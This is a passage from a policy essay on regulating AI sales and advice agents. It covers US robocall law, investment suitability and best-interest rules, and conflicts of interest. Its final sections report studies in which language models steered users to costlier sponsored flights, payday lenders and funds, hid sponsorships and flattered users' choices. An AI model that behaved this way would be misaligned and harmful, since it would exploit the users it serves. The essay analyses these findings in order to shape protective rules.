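In *Howard v. Republican National Committee*, decided in January 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that the restriction applies only when a call begins with the artificial or prerecorded voice (Backman and Taub, 2026, *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback*). That case concerned a video attached to a text message, but a company could try to use the same reasoning to avoid the restriction by having a person say hello and then hand the customer to an AI voice.

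### What a violation costs

Shearman & Sterling's *The FCC Confirms That the TCPA Applies to AI-Generated Robocalls* notes that the TCPA provides $500 in damages for each violation. A court may triple that if the violation was wilful. A company that made 100,000 AI calls without consent would owe $50 million, or up to $150 million if a court tripled the damages.

The calls themselves are cheap. If an AI voice costs 10 cents a minute and the average call lasts two minutes, the campaign's 100,000 calls cost $20,000. Human callers at $20 an hour would cost about $67,000 for the same talking time, not counting the wait between calls. If one call in 1,000 produces a sale worth $1,200 in profit, the AI campaign earns $120,000, or $100,000 after paying for the calls.

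A company that could pay the full $50 million should expect to lose money on the campaign if the chance of having to pay is above 1 in 500. A shell company with $150,000 in the bank can lose only that amount, so it should expect to profit unless the chance of being caught and made to pay is above two in three. Raising the damages to $5,000 a call would not change the shell company's threshold.

Large companies can be made to pay for illegal sales calls. In *Krakauer v. Dish Network*, a jury awarded $400 for each of about 51,000 calls to numbers on the do-not-call registry. The judge tripled the total to about $61 million, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2019.

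Government fines on robocallers have a much worse record. No one knows what share of illegal callers is ever identified, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that the FCC had collected $6,790 of the $208.4 million in fines it had imposed since 2015, and the FTC had collected $121 million of $1.5 billion since 2004. At those rates, a $50 million penalty would bring in about $1,600 for the FCC or $4 million for the FTC.

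The best-known AI case follows the same pattern. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and suggested they skip the primary election. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. Kramer said he would not pay, and a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. It also agreed to file annual compliance reports until August 2027, according to Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker for August* (2024). Both penalties concerned false or poorly verified caller ID, so neither tested the ban on artificial voices. Lingo had a network to run and settled, which suggests that pressure on carriers may work where fines on callers don't.

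Private plaintiffs have also begun suing over AI sales calls. In *Finley v. Altrua Ministries*, the plaintiff alleges that a healthcare marketer left at least five messages in an AI-generated voice without consent, according to Klein Moynihan Turco's *Let's Be Real*. At the basic rate of $500 per message, five messages would bring $2,500. Such claims are a serious threat only when lawyers can combine thousands of them in a class action against a company with money.

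### When the agent writes, or the customer starts

Much of this law does not apply to an AI agent that sends text messages. Courts have held that a text is not a "voice", including in *Risher v. Adecco* (2022, summarised by JD Supra), a case about a recruitment company's chatbot. An agent that texts people from a list is also not an autodialler under *Duguid*.

The do-not-call rules remain, but in July 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that people can't sue under them over texts either. The court reasoned that Congress allowed suits over repeated "telephone calls" in 1991, a year before anyone sent a text message, according to Manatt's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Telephone Calls”*. The Ninth Circuit had held in *Howard* that texts are "calls", but under a different part of the Act, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Texts Are Calls Under the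 TCPA* (2026) reports. In Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, someone on the registry who keeps getting sales texts from an AI agent must therefore rely on an agency to act or on whatever protection state law offers.

A customer's claim is weaker still if the customer writes first. Sait Kurmangaliyev texted Delta Air Lines to cancel a flight and get a refund. The airline's virtual assistant refused the refund and sent a satisfaction survey. Kurmangaliyev replied "STOP", but the assistant did not recognise the reply and repeated the survey question. A federal court in New York dismissed the resulting TCPA claim. According to TCPAWorld's *Delta Sticks the Landing* (2026), the court found no voice and no sign of an autodialler, and it stressed that the customer had started the exchange. The assistant was not selling anything, but the first two reasons would still apply if it had offered travel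 insurance.

The table shows how the rules would probably apply to four kinds of contact with a consumer who has given no consent.

| Contact | United States (federal law) | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI voice agent phones to sell | Illegal | Illegal, if generated speech counts as "recorded matter" | Illegal |
| An AI agent texts a stranger to sell | Illegal if the number is on the registry, but private suits are limited | Illegal | Illegal |
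| A shopping app's assistant sends a sales message days after a chat | Usually outside the contact rules | Arguably electronic mail, which needs consent unless the customer exception applies | Arguably the same |
| The customer opens a chat about something else and the assistant raises a product | Outside the contact rules | Usually outside, with a possible exception for investments | Usually outside |

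The possible exception for investments comes from Britain's Financial Promotion Order, which sets out when unauthorised companies may promote them. The order treats unsolicited conversations more strictly than solicited ones. A conversation that the customer began counts as solicited only if it was clear from the start that it would cover the kind of investment being promoted. So a saver who opens an assistant for help with a retirement speech has not solicited a pitch for fund A. The order covers telephone calls and "other interactive dialogue", but it treats a lasting record as a sign that a communication falls outside this category, so a spoken assistant fits the category better than a typed chat does.

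In *StWL v eprimo* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that advertisements displayed among the messages in a free email inbox needed the user's consent because they looked like emails. A court could extend that reasoning to an offer that looks like part of a chatbot's reply. The analogy is imperfect, because people open an inbox to read messages from others and a chatbot to get answers.

### A limit on unprompted selling

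American telephone law already limits how a seller may make further offers during a call that the customer placed. Under the FTC's 2003 amendments, a seller who "upsells", or offers something further after the first transaction in the same call, must disclose that it is making a new sales offer. Lustigman explains in *New Up-Sell Rules Challenge (tele)Marketers* that further duties apply when the seller already holds the customer's payment details. An AI agent with a stored card is in the same position, but the rule covers telephone sales, not a chat in an app.

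An equivalent rule for conversations could bar an agent from raising a product that earns its deployer money unless the user has asked about that kind of product or separately agreed to hear offers about it. If the user declines, the agent would have to wait for the user to bring the product up again, even in later conversations. The consent requirement borrows from the Financial Promotion Order and from the subject limit that the Eleventh Circuit struck down. The ban on asking again copies the company's own do-not-call list, and it matters more for software because software can cheaply try again every week.

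Deployers would object that such a rule blocks useful reminders. An assistant that knows a customer's car insurance expires on Friday should mention it, and few customers would want a rule that prevented this. The FCC faces the same problem with calls. Its draft order separates informational calls, which contain no advertising, from telemarketing. It also cites a survey in which 62% of respondents worried that opting out of one kind of message would stop their bank's fraud alerts.

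The rule above covers only products that pay the deployer, so it would allow the insurance reminder. The assistant could also warn the saver that a fund's charges look high. It could not add a good offer from an insurer that pays a referral fee, unless the customer had agreed to hear such offers. Companies will try to combine helpful messages with sales offers. In *Chesbro v. Best Buy* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that automated calls reminding customers to use their reward points were telemarketing, because using the points meant shopping at Best Buy.

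Deciding what counts as the same kind of product would be harder. Most people who ask about phones would accept an offer of a phone case, but they might object to an offer of a loan to pay for the phone. A regulator could define the category narrowly for credit, insurance and investments, and more loosely for accessories, where a bad purchase costs little. This would still block some helpful suggestions, but a deployer could recover many of them by asking once whether the user wants to hear about related products.

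The rule would not protect the saver who asks where to put $40,000. Because the saver raised the subject, the assistant may name fund A at once, and any protection has to come from rules about the recommendation itself.

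## Testing whether a recommendation suits the customer

A suitability duty applies when an authorised firm recommends a fund to the saver. An adviser can describe fund A accurately and still break this duty by recommending it to someone it does not fit. An adviser who knows nothing about the customer also breaks it, even if the recommended fund happens to fit, because the advice had no reasonable basis.

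### The steps of a suitable recommendation

Suppose the saver takes the $40,000 to a human adviser in the United States. The adviser first collects facts, including the saver's age, income, debts, other investments, tax status, experience, tolerance for risk, and when they will need the money. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on the care obligations of brokers and investment advisers says that an adviser who cannot get enough of this information should generally not recommend anything. The bulletin gives the staff's views and has no legal force, but it is the fullest American account of how the procedure should work.

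The adviser must also understand the fund, including its aims, its charges, how easily the saver could sell it, and how it would probably perform in a bad market. The adviser cannot rely solely on the firm's list of approved funds. An AI agent needs current product data, because the charges it learned in training may be years out of date.

Next the adviser compares the fund with reasonable alternatives. The SEC staff want the adviser to start this comparison early, with a broad range of investments, and then narrow the range, rather than use the comparison to justify a choice already made. Comparing only different versions of one fund would not be enough. The adviser must always consider cost over the whole time the customer expects to hold the investment, though the cheapest option is not always the right one.

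The adviser may then recommend a fund that matches the saver's circumstances, and should record why. American rules don't require a written comparison of the alternatives, but SEC staff warn that a firm without one may struggle to show it complied. European firms must give retail customers a report explaining how the advice suits them.

A firm with a short list of products cannot simply recommend the best of them, because even the best may be wrong for the customer. If the assistant's operator offers only fund A and similar funds, the correct answer may be that the operator has nothing suitable for this saver.

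### The American, European and British rules

FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, usually called Rule 2111, divides the duty into three parts:

- **Reasonable-basis suitability:** the broker must understand the investment and reasonably believe that it suits at least some investors.
- **Customer-specific suitability:** the broker must reasonably believe that it suits this customer.
- **Quantitative suitability:** a series of trades must not be excessive when taken together, even if each one looks sensible alone.

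Brokers cannot disclaim these responsibilities, so a brokerage would still have them if its chatbot recommended a fund and added "this is not financial advice".

Since June 2020, Regulation Best Interest has replaced Rule 2111 for brokers' recommendations to people investing for personal or family purposes. Rule 2111 still covers other customers, such as companies. eCFR's *Regulation best interest* sets out a care obligation with the same three parts, but the broker must reasonably believe that the recommendation is in the customer's "best interest" and must weigh its costs as well as its risks and rewards. The broker also may not put its own interest ahead of the customer's.

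The change matters for fund A. A conventional fund charging 1.5% might well be "suitable" for many 58-year-olds because its risks fit their needs, but it is much harder to call it in their best interest when a similar fund charges 0.2%. Investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in another person's interest. SEC staff believe this duty generally leads to much the same result as the best-interest standard.

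In the European Union, the main provision is Article 54 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016). A recommended transaction must meet the client's objectives, including their risk tolerance. The client must be able to bear the possible losses and have enough knowledge and experience to understand the risks. Firms must also have procedures for assessing whether an equivalent product could meet the client's needs, taking cost and complexity into account.

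Under Article 54, when a firm advises through an automated or semi-automated system, its responsibility for assessing suitability "shall not be reduced by the use of an electronic system". A bank that let a language model recommend funds would therefore owe its customers the same assessment as if an employee had advised them.

Britain inherited these rules, and the FCA moved them into its own handbook in October 2025. *PS25/13* (2025) says the move kept their substance. The current text, *COBS 9A Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)*, still bars a firm from making a recommendation if it lacks the necessary information or if none of its products is suitable.

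The UK and the EU are both reducing how much an adviser has to ask. *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions* (Wraight, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the FCA published final rules for advice on a narrow question, which take effect on 2 June 2027. The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice* explains that firms need to consider only the information relevant to that advice. They may not have to assess the customer's experience if the product is also meant for beginners, and they don't need elaborate questionnaires to measure attitudes to risk. A question about where to put $40,000 could be handled this way, provided the firm clearly explains the limits of the advice.

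The EU has agreed a similar change. Advisers who offer diversified, simple and low-cost products will not have to assess the customer's knowledge and experience, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament EU Council agreement on retail investment package*. Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* estimates that most of the package should apply from around the second quarter of 2029. Fund B might qualify for the lighter test, but Fund A probably would not because it charges 1.5% a year, so the change would make the cheaper fund slightly easier to recommend.

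### Fund A against fund B

The gap widens if the saver leaves the money alone for ten years instead of nine, again with both funds earning 5% a year before charges. Fund A grows by 3.5% a year after its charge, and $40,000 × 1.035¹⁰ is about $56,400. Fund B grows by 4.8%, and $40,000 × 1.048¹⁰ is about $63,900. The saver who took fund A ends up with about $7,500 less, a loss of nearly a third of fund B's gain. To match fund B, fund A would have to earn 1.3 percentage points a year more before charges.

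If the two funds hold much the same investments, it is hard to think of a good reason to put new money into fund A. In settlements over similar facts in 2021 and 2022, the SEC found that three advisers had failed to consider cheaper money-market funds when choosing or recommending funds that generated revenue-sharing payments. But if the funds differ, or the saver already owns one of them, the answer depends on the details.

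| What the adviser learns | Could it justify fund A? |
|---|---|
| Fund B holds only shares and the saver could not afford a 30% fall, while fund A is much steadier | Yes, if no cheaper fund is equally steady |
| Fund A guarantees a minimum payout at 67, and the saver needs that certainty | Yes, if the guarantee is worth its cost and no cheaper product offers one |
| The saver already owns fund A and would pay tax or an exit charge on leaving | Yes, if the cost of leaving is high enough |
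| Fund A has outperformed fund B for five years | Not by itself, because the saver needs the lead to continue |
| The saver has heard of fund A and likes the name | No |
| Fund A is the only fund the operator offers | No |
| Fund A pays the operator | No |
| The saver owes $15,000 on credit cards at 20% interest | No, and fund B is probably wrong too until the saver has paid off the cards |

Over ten years, staying in fund A is better only if moving would cost the saver more than about $4,700 upfront. If the saver needs the money after one year, the threshold is about $500. An assistant therefore cannot answer properly without information on whether the $40,000 is already invested and when the saver will spend it.

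### How the duty transferred to robo-advisers

Robo-advisers, which build portfolios from questionnaires, gave regulators their first large test of suitability without a human adviser. According to Caspi, Felber and Gillis in *Generative AI and the Future of Financial Advice Regulation*, early critics argued that a preset questionnaire would miss vital facts and that software would overlook what a person reveals in conversation. Defenders replied that most robo-advisers used simple, transparent rules that could still match a portfolio to a customer's needs.

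Regulators mostly sided with the defenders and applied the existing duty. In 2017 guidance, SEC staff told robo-advisers to consider whether their questions were clear and gathered enough information, and how the service handled contradictory answers. Someone who says they cannot accept any loss and then chooses the riskiest portfolio should get a follow-up question. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, defines robo-advice in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* as advice or portfolio management through an automated or semi-automated system that clients use. An investment firm's chatbot would fit that definition.

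The FCA reviewed automated services in 2018 and said it expected them to meet the same standards as traditional ones. But it found problems with their suitability assessments, disclosures and treatment of vulnerable customers, according to Ellis in *FCA slams automated investment providers*.

These failures were easy to find because a questionnaire with eight questions and four possible answers to each has 65,536 combinations, and a firm can check by computer which portfolio each one produces. A firm can't list every possible conversation with a language model in the same way. Caspi and colleagues conclude that the complexity of these models would make it almost impossible to prove whether they comply with the rules.

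That conclusion seems too pessimistic. Regulators cannot observe a human adviser's thoughts either. The SEC staff describe the test as objective and say it depends on the recommendation and the customer's circumstances at the time. A firm can record which facts its agent used, which funds it compared and what each charged. It can also let the language model conduct the conversation while a rule-based program chooses the fund. The choice of fund would then be as easy to check as a robo-adviser's, though the model could still misunderstand the saver or oversell the result.

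### What changes in an open conversation

A robo-adviser uses only what the customer enters, but a chatbot can also infer facts the customer never stated. It might infer from a cheerful tone that the customer tolerates risk, or from a question asked last spring that they still have a mortgage. Under EU and UK rules, firms may generally rely on what customers tell them unless the information is plainly wrong, incomplete or out of date, but nothing in those rules gives the same protection to a guess. The safest design is for the agent to read back the facts that matter and ask the customer to correct them: "I'm assuming you won't need this money before 67 and have no expensive debts. Is that right?"

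Conversation can also bring out facts that the writers of a questionnaire didn't anticipate. If the saver mentions that their partner has just become seriously ill, a good assistant would ask whether the saver might need some of the money soon.

Two savers in the same position may also get different answers because they phrased the question differently. "Is fund A any good?" may prompt the model to defend fund A, while "What should I do with $40,000?" may prompt it to compare options. A human adviser's answers vary too, but a firm that deploys one model to millions of people can test for this in advance by giving the model the same facts in several hundred phrasings and checking whether it recommends a different fund. Some variation in tone is harmless, but the choice of fund should not depend on the wording of the question.

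Language models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Suppose the saver tells the agent they plan to put the whole $40,000 into one technology company. Under the FCA's rules, a firm that cannot recommend a trade may still carry it out on the client's instructions, though it should get written confirmation and may have to check that the client understands the risks. But an agent that replies "Great choice, that fits your goals" has probably made a recommendation, and the saver's enthusiasm would not make that recommendation suitable. Before placing any order, the agent should say clearly that it does not recommend the plan.

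The advice may also continue after the purchase. A saver can ask the assistant every week whether to keep fund A, and an explicit recommendation to hold an investment counts as a recommendation under Rule 2111. The firm may have to update its information about the saver when it has reason to think their circumstances have changed. A firm whose chatbot remembers past conversations will often have such a reason, because the saver may mention a divorce while asking for help with a letter.

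Frequent contact also makes excessive trading more likely. If an agent moved the money every year to a new fund with fund B's charges, at a cost of 1% each time, the saver would have about $57,800 after ten years instead of $63,900. EU and UK firms must be able to show that the benefits of a switch exceed its costs. Each move might have a plausible reason, but the American rules on a series of trades address the cumulative loss. A deployer could enforce both requirements by having the software add up the past year's trading costs before it suggests another trade.

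### How language models have performed

Tests published in 2025 suggest that language models can fit a portfolio to a clearly described investor, but are less reliable on charges and users' mistakes. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 models for portfolios for 64 invented investors who differed in risk tolerance, home country, experience, gender and interest in sustainability. The models generally adjusted the portfolios sensibly to these characteristics, and the larger models did so better. The portfolios would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones, but this is weak evidence because the models may have learned from their training data which investments did well.

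*Biased echoes*, by Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, is less favourable. Across four studies, models suggested portfolios that were riskier in five ways: they concentrated too much on particular countries and on particular industries, chased recent trends, relied on active investment choices and cost more. Instructions meant to correct these biases only partly worked. The finding on costs matters most for the $40,000 case, because it suggests a model could favour an expensive fund even when nobody pays for the recommendation.

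The British consumer group Which? tested six AI tools with 40 questions on money, law, health and travel. One question was how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, although the limit on payments into these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not point out the error and gave advice that could have led a user to exceed the limit.

All three tests used models that newer ones have replaced, so the error rates are probably out of date. The tests' design is a more lasting problem. Fieberg and colleagues supplied each investor's characteristics, so the model didn't have to ask about them. A better test would give the model a simulated customer who reveals the credit-card debt only when asked, and count how often the model asks before recommending a fund.

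### When a model's job is to sell

A company can also change the quality of advice by telling the model to sell. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) argues that advising and selling are different tasks because an adviser should help the buyer compare options and leave them free to buy nothing, while a sales agent should also move a suitable buyer towards a purchase. Tannenbaum works at Aiso Research, part of AISO Boost, which is commercially associated with a sales agent called Javo, so the paper's conclusion that merchants need specialised sales agents favours its author's business.

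The paper first examines 279 older ChatGPT-type conversations that appeared to include a request for purchase advice. In these, 63 first replies contained a phrase such as "recommend" or "best option". None contained a phrase from a list of sales steps, such as "add to cart" or "start a trial". These counts don't measure the quality of the advice.

In newer data from 2026, GPT-5.4 suggested a specific transaction at least once for 7 of 42 questions that used words such as "buy" or "book", and for none of the 221 that asked only for a recommendation. The two groups contained different questions, so part of the gap may come from their subjects rather than their wording.

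Tannenbaum also ran an experiment with GPT-5 nano, a small, inexpensive model. The model received the same invented products and customers under two sets of instructions, one to act as a truthful general assistant and the other as a responsible sales representative. Rate limits blocked some replies, leaving only five complete pairs.

| Result in five matched cases | General assistant | Sales representative |
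|---|---|---|
| Proposed a concrete next step | 2 | 5 |
| Clearly chose the best-fitting product | 3 | 3 |
| Offered to do something it had no tools to do | 2 | 4 |

In one case, a customer looking for an office said they might outgrow it after six months. The general assistant failed to choose, while the sales version recommended a 24-month contract because the monthly price was lower. In another, both versions began by recommending a six-seat venue for a party of seven and corrected themselves further down, so a customer who read only the first line would have missed the correction. In a further case, outside the five pairs, a customer needed a confidential, soundproof room for therapy, but the only product was a shared desk with access to meeting rooms. The sales version acknowledged the mismatch but still discussed signing up.

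Five cases are too few to show how often this happens. The difference in next steps could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25), and the model was far from the most capable available. The office case is still a useful example of a suitability failure. The model had the decisive fact and recommended the wrong contract anyway, so requiring it to ask more questions would not have helped.

The paper also cites Tannenbaum's earlier field study of Javo, which covered 100 websites and 14.8 million visits. Among visitors who engaged with an agent, Javo reportedly raised the rate of purchases or other desired actions by 21.6% compared with a general-purpose model using the same tools. A conversion rate does not measure whether customers bought the right thing. Tannenbaum accepts that this figure alone is not enough and proposes that sales agents maximise suitable sales while treating the customer's requirements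 as hard limits.

### Extending the duty to ordinary goods

Sales law already has a narrow suitability rule. In most of the United States, the law implies a promise that goods will be fit for the buyer's purpose if the seller has reason to know that purpose and to know that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgement. British and EU consumer law have similar rules for purposes the buyer makes known. If a customer tells a shop's AI agent that they need a laptop for editing films and gets one that cannot run the software, they may have a claim, and the chat would be good evidence of what they said.

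But these rules do not help a customer who pays $1,200 for a laptop when the $700 model would have done everything they asked for, because the expensive one is also fit for the purpose. A fuller duty would require the agent to compare the two and mention the cheaper one.

The main objection is the cost of compliance. American regulators estimate that about 2,183 brokers spend 4.9 million hours a year complying with Regulation Best Interest, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Insists Brokers Prioritize Customers for Three More Years* (2026). That is about 2,260 hours each, slightly more than one full-time employee works in a year. British experience suggests that fear of liability can matter as much as the work. Simmons & Simmons' *CP26/10* reports that firms have struggled to offer simplified advice profitably because they see a legal risk in advising without knowing a customer's full circumstances.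 A full suitability duty for phone cables could lead shops to stop giving recommendations.

Software weakens part of this objection by making the questions cheaper to ask. A shop assistant earning $20 an hour costs about $1.67 for five minutes of questions, a large share of the profit on a $15 cable. An AI voice agent at 10 cents a minute could ask the same questions for 50 cents, and a typed chat could cost less. But the customer would still have to answer them, and few people want to spend five minutes doing that before they buy a cable.

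A lighter duty could avoid most of these questions. The agent could not recommend a product that conflicted with what the customer had already said, and it would have to tell the customer when nothing fitted, but it would not have to investigate the customer. European insurance law has a similar rule: any policy a seller proposes must be consistent with the customer's "demands and needs", even if the seller gives no advice. For purchases above, say, $500, the agent could also be required to mention the cheapest product in its catalogue that met the stated needs. The customer could still choose the $1,200 laptop because they liked the screen.

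This duty would have caught the office contract and the therapy desk. It would give less protection to someone who says only "I need a laptop", and it would give merchants a reason to avoid learning more, since a recommendation can't contradict facts about the customer that the agent doesn't have. EU investment rules already forbid firms to discourage clients from providing the information needed for a suitability assessment, and a rule for goods would need a similar ban.

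## Limiting the seller's conflict of interest

A suitability duty usually leaves several acceptable products, and the adviser can then recommend the one that earns them the most. The lighter duty for ordinary goods has the same gap, because a shop's agent could mention the cheapest adequate laptop and then praise at length the one that earns the shop more. Legislators have tried to close the gap by requiring firms to manage conflicts of interest, by requiring advisers to be loyal to their customers and, most strictly, by banning the payments that create the conflict.

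### How pay affects human advice

To measure the problem, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) sent people posing as customers to life-insurance agents in India. Many of the customers needed term insurance, which is cheap and pays out only if the holder dies within a set period. Agents earned much more from whole-life policies, which combine insurance with savings at a poor return. They recommended whole life in 60% to 80% of visits, even when the customer had signalled a need for term insurance. They also tended to agree with whatever the customer already believed, as sycophantic language models do.

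In a study published in 2012, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent pretend clients on nearly 300 visits to advisers around Boston. Some of the clients already held cheap index funds much like fund B. Advisers recommended actively managed funds, which usually cost more, in about half of the visits, and encouraged index funds in only 7.5%. An adviser might therefore talk a saver out of a sensible choice.

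### Managing the conflict

Regulation Best Interest, the American rule for brokers' recommendations, mostly requires brokerages to manage their conflicts of interest. Its conflict obligation requires a brokerage to have written policies for identifying conflicts and, at a minimum, disclosing them. Beyond disclosure, the brokerage must weaken incentives that would lead an individual broker to put the broker's or the firm's interest first, for instance by paying the same commission on similar funds. If it offers only a limited range, such as its own funds, it must prevent that limit from leading to recommendations that put its interest ahead of the customer's. It must also abolish sales contests, quotas and bonuses for selling particular securities within a limited period.

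These duties fit software badly. The duty to weaken incentives covers only those that affect "a natural person", so it applies to a broker paid to sell fund A but not to a chatbot instructed to favour it. The brokerage still may not put its own interest first when the chatbot makes a recommendation. The ban on contests is a closer fit, because a brokerage that added "feature fund A this month" to its agent's instructions would be running something like a sales drive, although its lawyers could argue that an instruction is neither a contest nor a bonus.

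### A duty of loyalty

The Supreme Court recognised in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963) that American investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty. The adviser in that case bought shares, recommended them to clients as long-term investments, and sold its own holding when the price rose. The Court held that the SEC could make the adviser disclose this practice without proving that the adviser had meant to harm clients or that clients had lost money.

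The SEC explained in 2019 that an adviser must either eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent. An adviser can therefore often keep a payment from a fund if the client knowingly agrees to it. The client's consent does not excuse bad advice, because the adviser must still act in the client's best interest.

The best evidence that such a duty works comes from annuities, contracts in which an insurer takes a saver's money and later pays it back as income. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi compared annuity sales in US states that impose a fiduciary duty on brokers with sales in states that do not. They found that the duty raised the risk-adjusted returns on the annuities brokers sold by about 0.25 percentage points a year, or $100 in the first year on $40,000. They concluded that the duty worked partly by constraining bad advice directly, not only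 by raising firms' costs.

Egan, Ge and Tang studied variable annuities, whose value depends on investments. Insurers typically paid brokers more for selling the worse ones, and sales were about five times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. In 2016 the US Department of Labor issued a rule to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard on retirement accounts, and sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 2018. Firms had evidently changed what they sold because they expected to be held to the duty, which suggests that the threat of liability accounts for much of the effect of such a rule.

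### Banning the payment

Since the end of 2012, Britain has barred firms that advise on retail investments from taking commission on new sales. Customers agree a charge with the adviser instead. The Netherlands banned commission on mortgages, life insurance and other complex products in 2013, and on investment services a year later. Australia banned most "conflicted remuneration" from July 2013 and added a duty to act in the client's best interests. But it exempted life insurance and let many existing commissions continue until 2021.

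The British ban seems to have lowered the price of investments. A review for the FCA in 2014 found that product charges had fallen by at least as much as the old commissions, and that sales had shifted away from products that used to pay the highest commissions. Some customers paid more for advice. In the Netherlands, a government evaluation published in 2018 concluded that firms had less reason to push particular products, although some customers were reluctant to pay an adviser directly.

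Small savers in Britain appear to have lost access to financial advice. The share of advisory firms that wanted new clients to have more than £100,000 rose from about 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015, according to a review by the Treasury and the FCA. Britain raised the qualifications advisers needed at the same time, so the commission ban was not the only cause. But advising someone with £30,000 takes nearly as long as advising someone with £300,000, and commissions had spread the cost of advice across all buyers.

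This objection is weaker for AI agents. A human adviser who spends five hours on the saver's case at $200 an hour charges $1,000, or 2.5% of the $40,000. An hour with an AI voice agent at 10 cents a minute costs $6. Suppose fund A pays the operator a third of its 1.5% charge, or $200 in the first year. The operator could give up that payment, charge the saver $20 and still cover the cost of the conversation. It would also have to pay for compliance and occasional compensation, but it could spread the fixed part of those costs over many more customers than a human adviser can.

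Australia's experience shows a different weakness, which is that a firm profits from selling its own products even if nobody pays a commission. In 2018 the financial regulator, ASIC, reported on the advice businesses of the country's five largest financial institutions. Outside companies supplied 79% of the products on the firms' approved lists, yet 68% of clients' money went into the firms' own products. ASIC also examined files in which advisers had recommended moving a pension into an in-house product. In 75% of them, the advisers had not shown that they complied with the best-interests duty.

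Removing the payment also doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) examined the personal accounts of thousands of Canadian advisers. The advisers invested much as their clients did: they traded often, chased recent returns and preferred expensive, actively managed funds. Their own returns were about as poor as their clients'. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, so they apparently weren't doing it to impress clients.

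*Biased echoes* found that language models suggested costlier portfolios even when nobody was paying them to, so a commission ban would need to be paired with a duty to recommend suitable investments.

### How models behave when someone pays

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University and the University of Washington, is the widest test of conflicts of interest in AI, covering 23 models from seven families. In most of the tests, the model served as an assistant for a flight-booking site that earned extra commission from sponsoring airlines. Its instructions encouraged it to favour the sponsors but did not require it to do so. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial and ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer. Two further tests used a study assistant and a person in financial trouble.

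| Situation | What would favour the company | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar flights, with the sponsored one almost twice the price | Recommending the sponsored flight | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time (Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, Claude 4.5 Opus 28%) |
| The customer asks to book an airline that is not a sponsor | Bringing up a sponsored flight | Every model did so at least sometimes, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning did so about 94% of the time |
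| The model describes both flights | Making the sponsored one sound better | Grok 4.1 Fast about 95%, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never |
| The model brings up a sponsored flight | Leaving out the sponsorship | 65% on average |
| The sponsored flight costs more | Leaving out the price | 21% on average, with the highest rates mostly in weaker models |
| The customer asks for help with a maths problem | Also promoting a sponsored study service | Grok 4.1 Fast 47%, Claude 4.5 Opus 25%, GPT-5.1 never |
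| A customer in financial trouble asks for advice | Recommending a sponsored payday lender | Over 60% for every model tested except Claude 4.5 Opus, which did so at most 1% of the time |

The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so a ban on lying would not have covered any of this behavior. Models recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

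Instructing models to act only in the customer's interest did not reliably make them do so. Most recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended it more than 90% of the time. A deployer therefore cannot assume that a one-sentence instruction will keep its conflict of interest from affecting the model's recommendations.

Wu and colleagues also tried to separate the models' motives with this formula:

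log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α − β × (extra price ÷ customer's wealth) + γ × commission

Here α is the model's basic tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is its sensitivity to the customer's loss, and γ is its sensitivity to the company's gain. Most models responded to the customer's loss, but they responded inconsistently to the size of the commission.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with GPT-3.5 Turbo and found the same pattern. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. Human brokers respond strongly to how much they earn, but this old model's recommendations depended mainly on whether the customer could afford the more expensive flight. A cap on commissions, which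 Australia uses for life insurance, might therefore do little to change a model's replies once the instruction is in place, though it could still make the deployer less interested in writing the instruction.

Maier and colleagues also ran the main tests on ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, including several released after the original study. On average, these models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 47% of the time. In the test with a customer in financial distress, they promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 replies. The 47% figure is uncertain because the researchers used other models to classify the replies, and a different classifier put it at 71%.

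The average fell from 47% to 1% when the customer added a short request for the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. This is useful for someone buying a flight, but it works partly because it tells the model what to choose. A saver would have to know that charges matter before asking for a table of them, and the table would still omit any fund that the operator had left out.

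A newer model gave a more reassuring result in a small artificial test, but only under a mild instruction. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), GPT-6 Sol asked an invented shopper one question before a separate program recommended one of two products. The mild instruction, which said the platform benefited from one product but the model should remain helpful, changed none of the 40 choices. When Li instead told the model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and avoid its rival's, the sponsored product's share rose from 40% to 70%, although the recommending program had no information about the sponsor.

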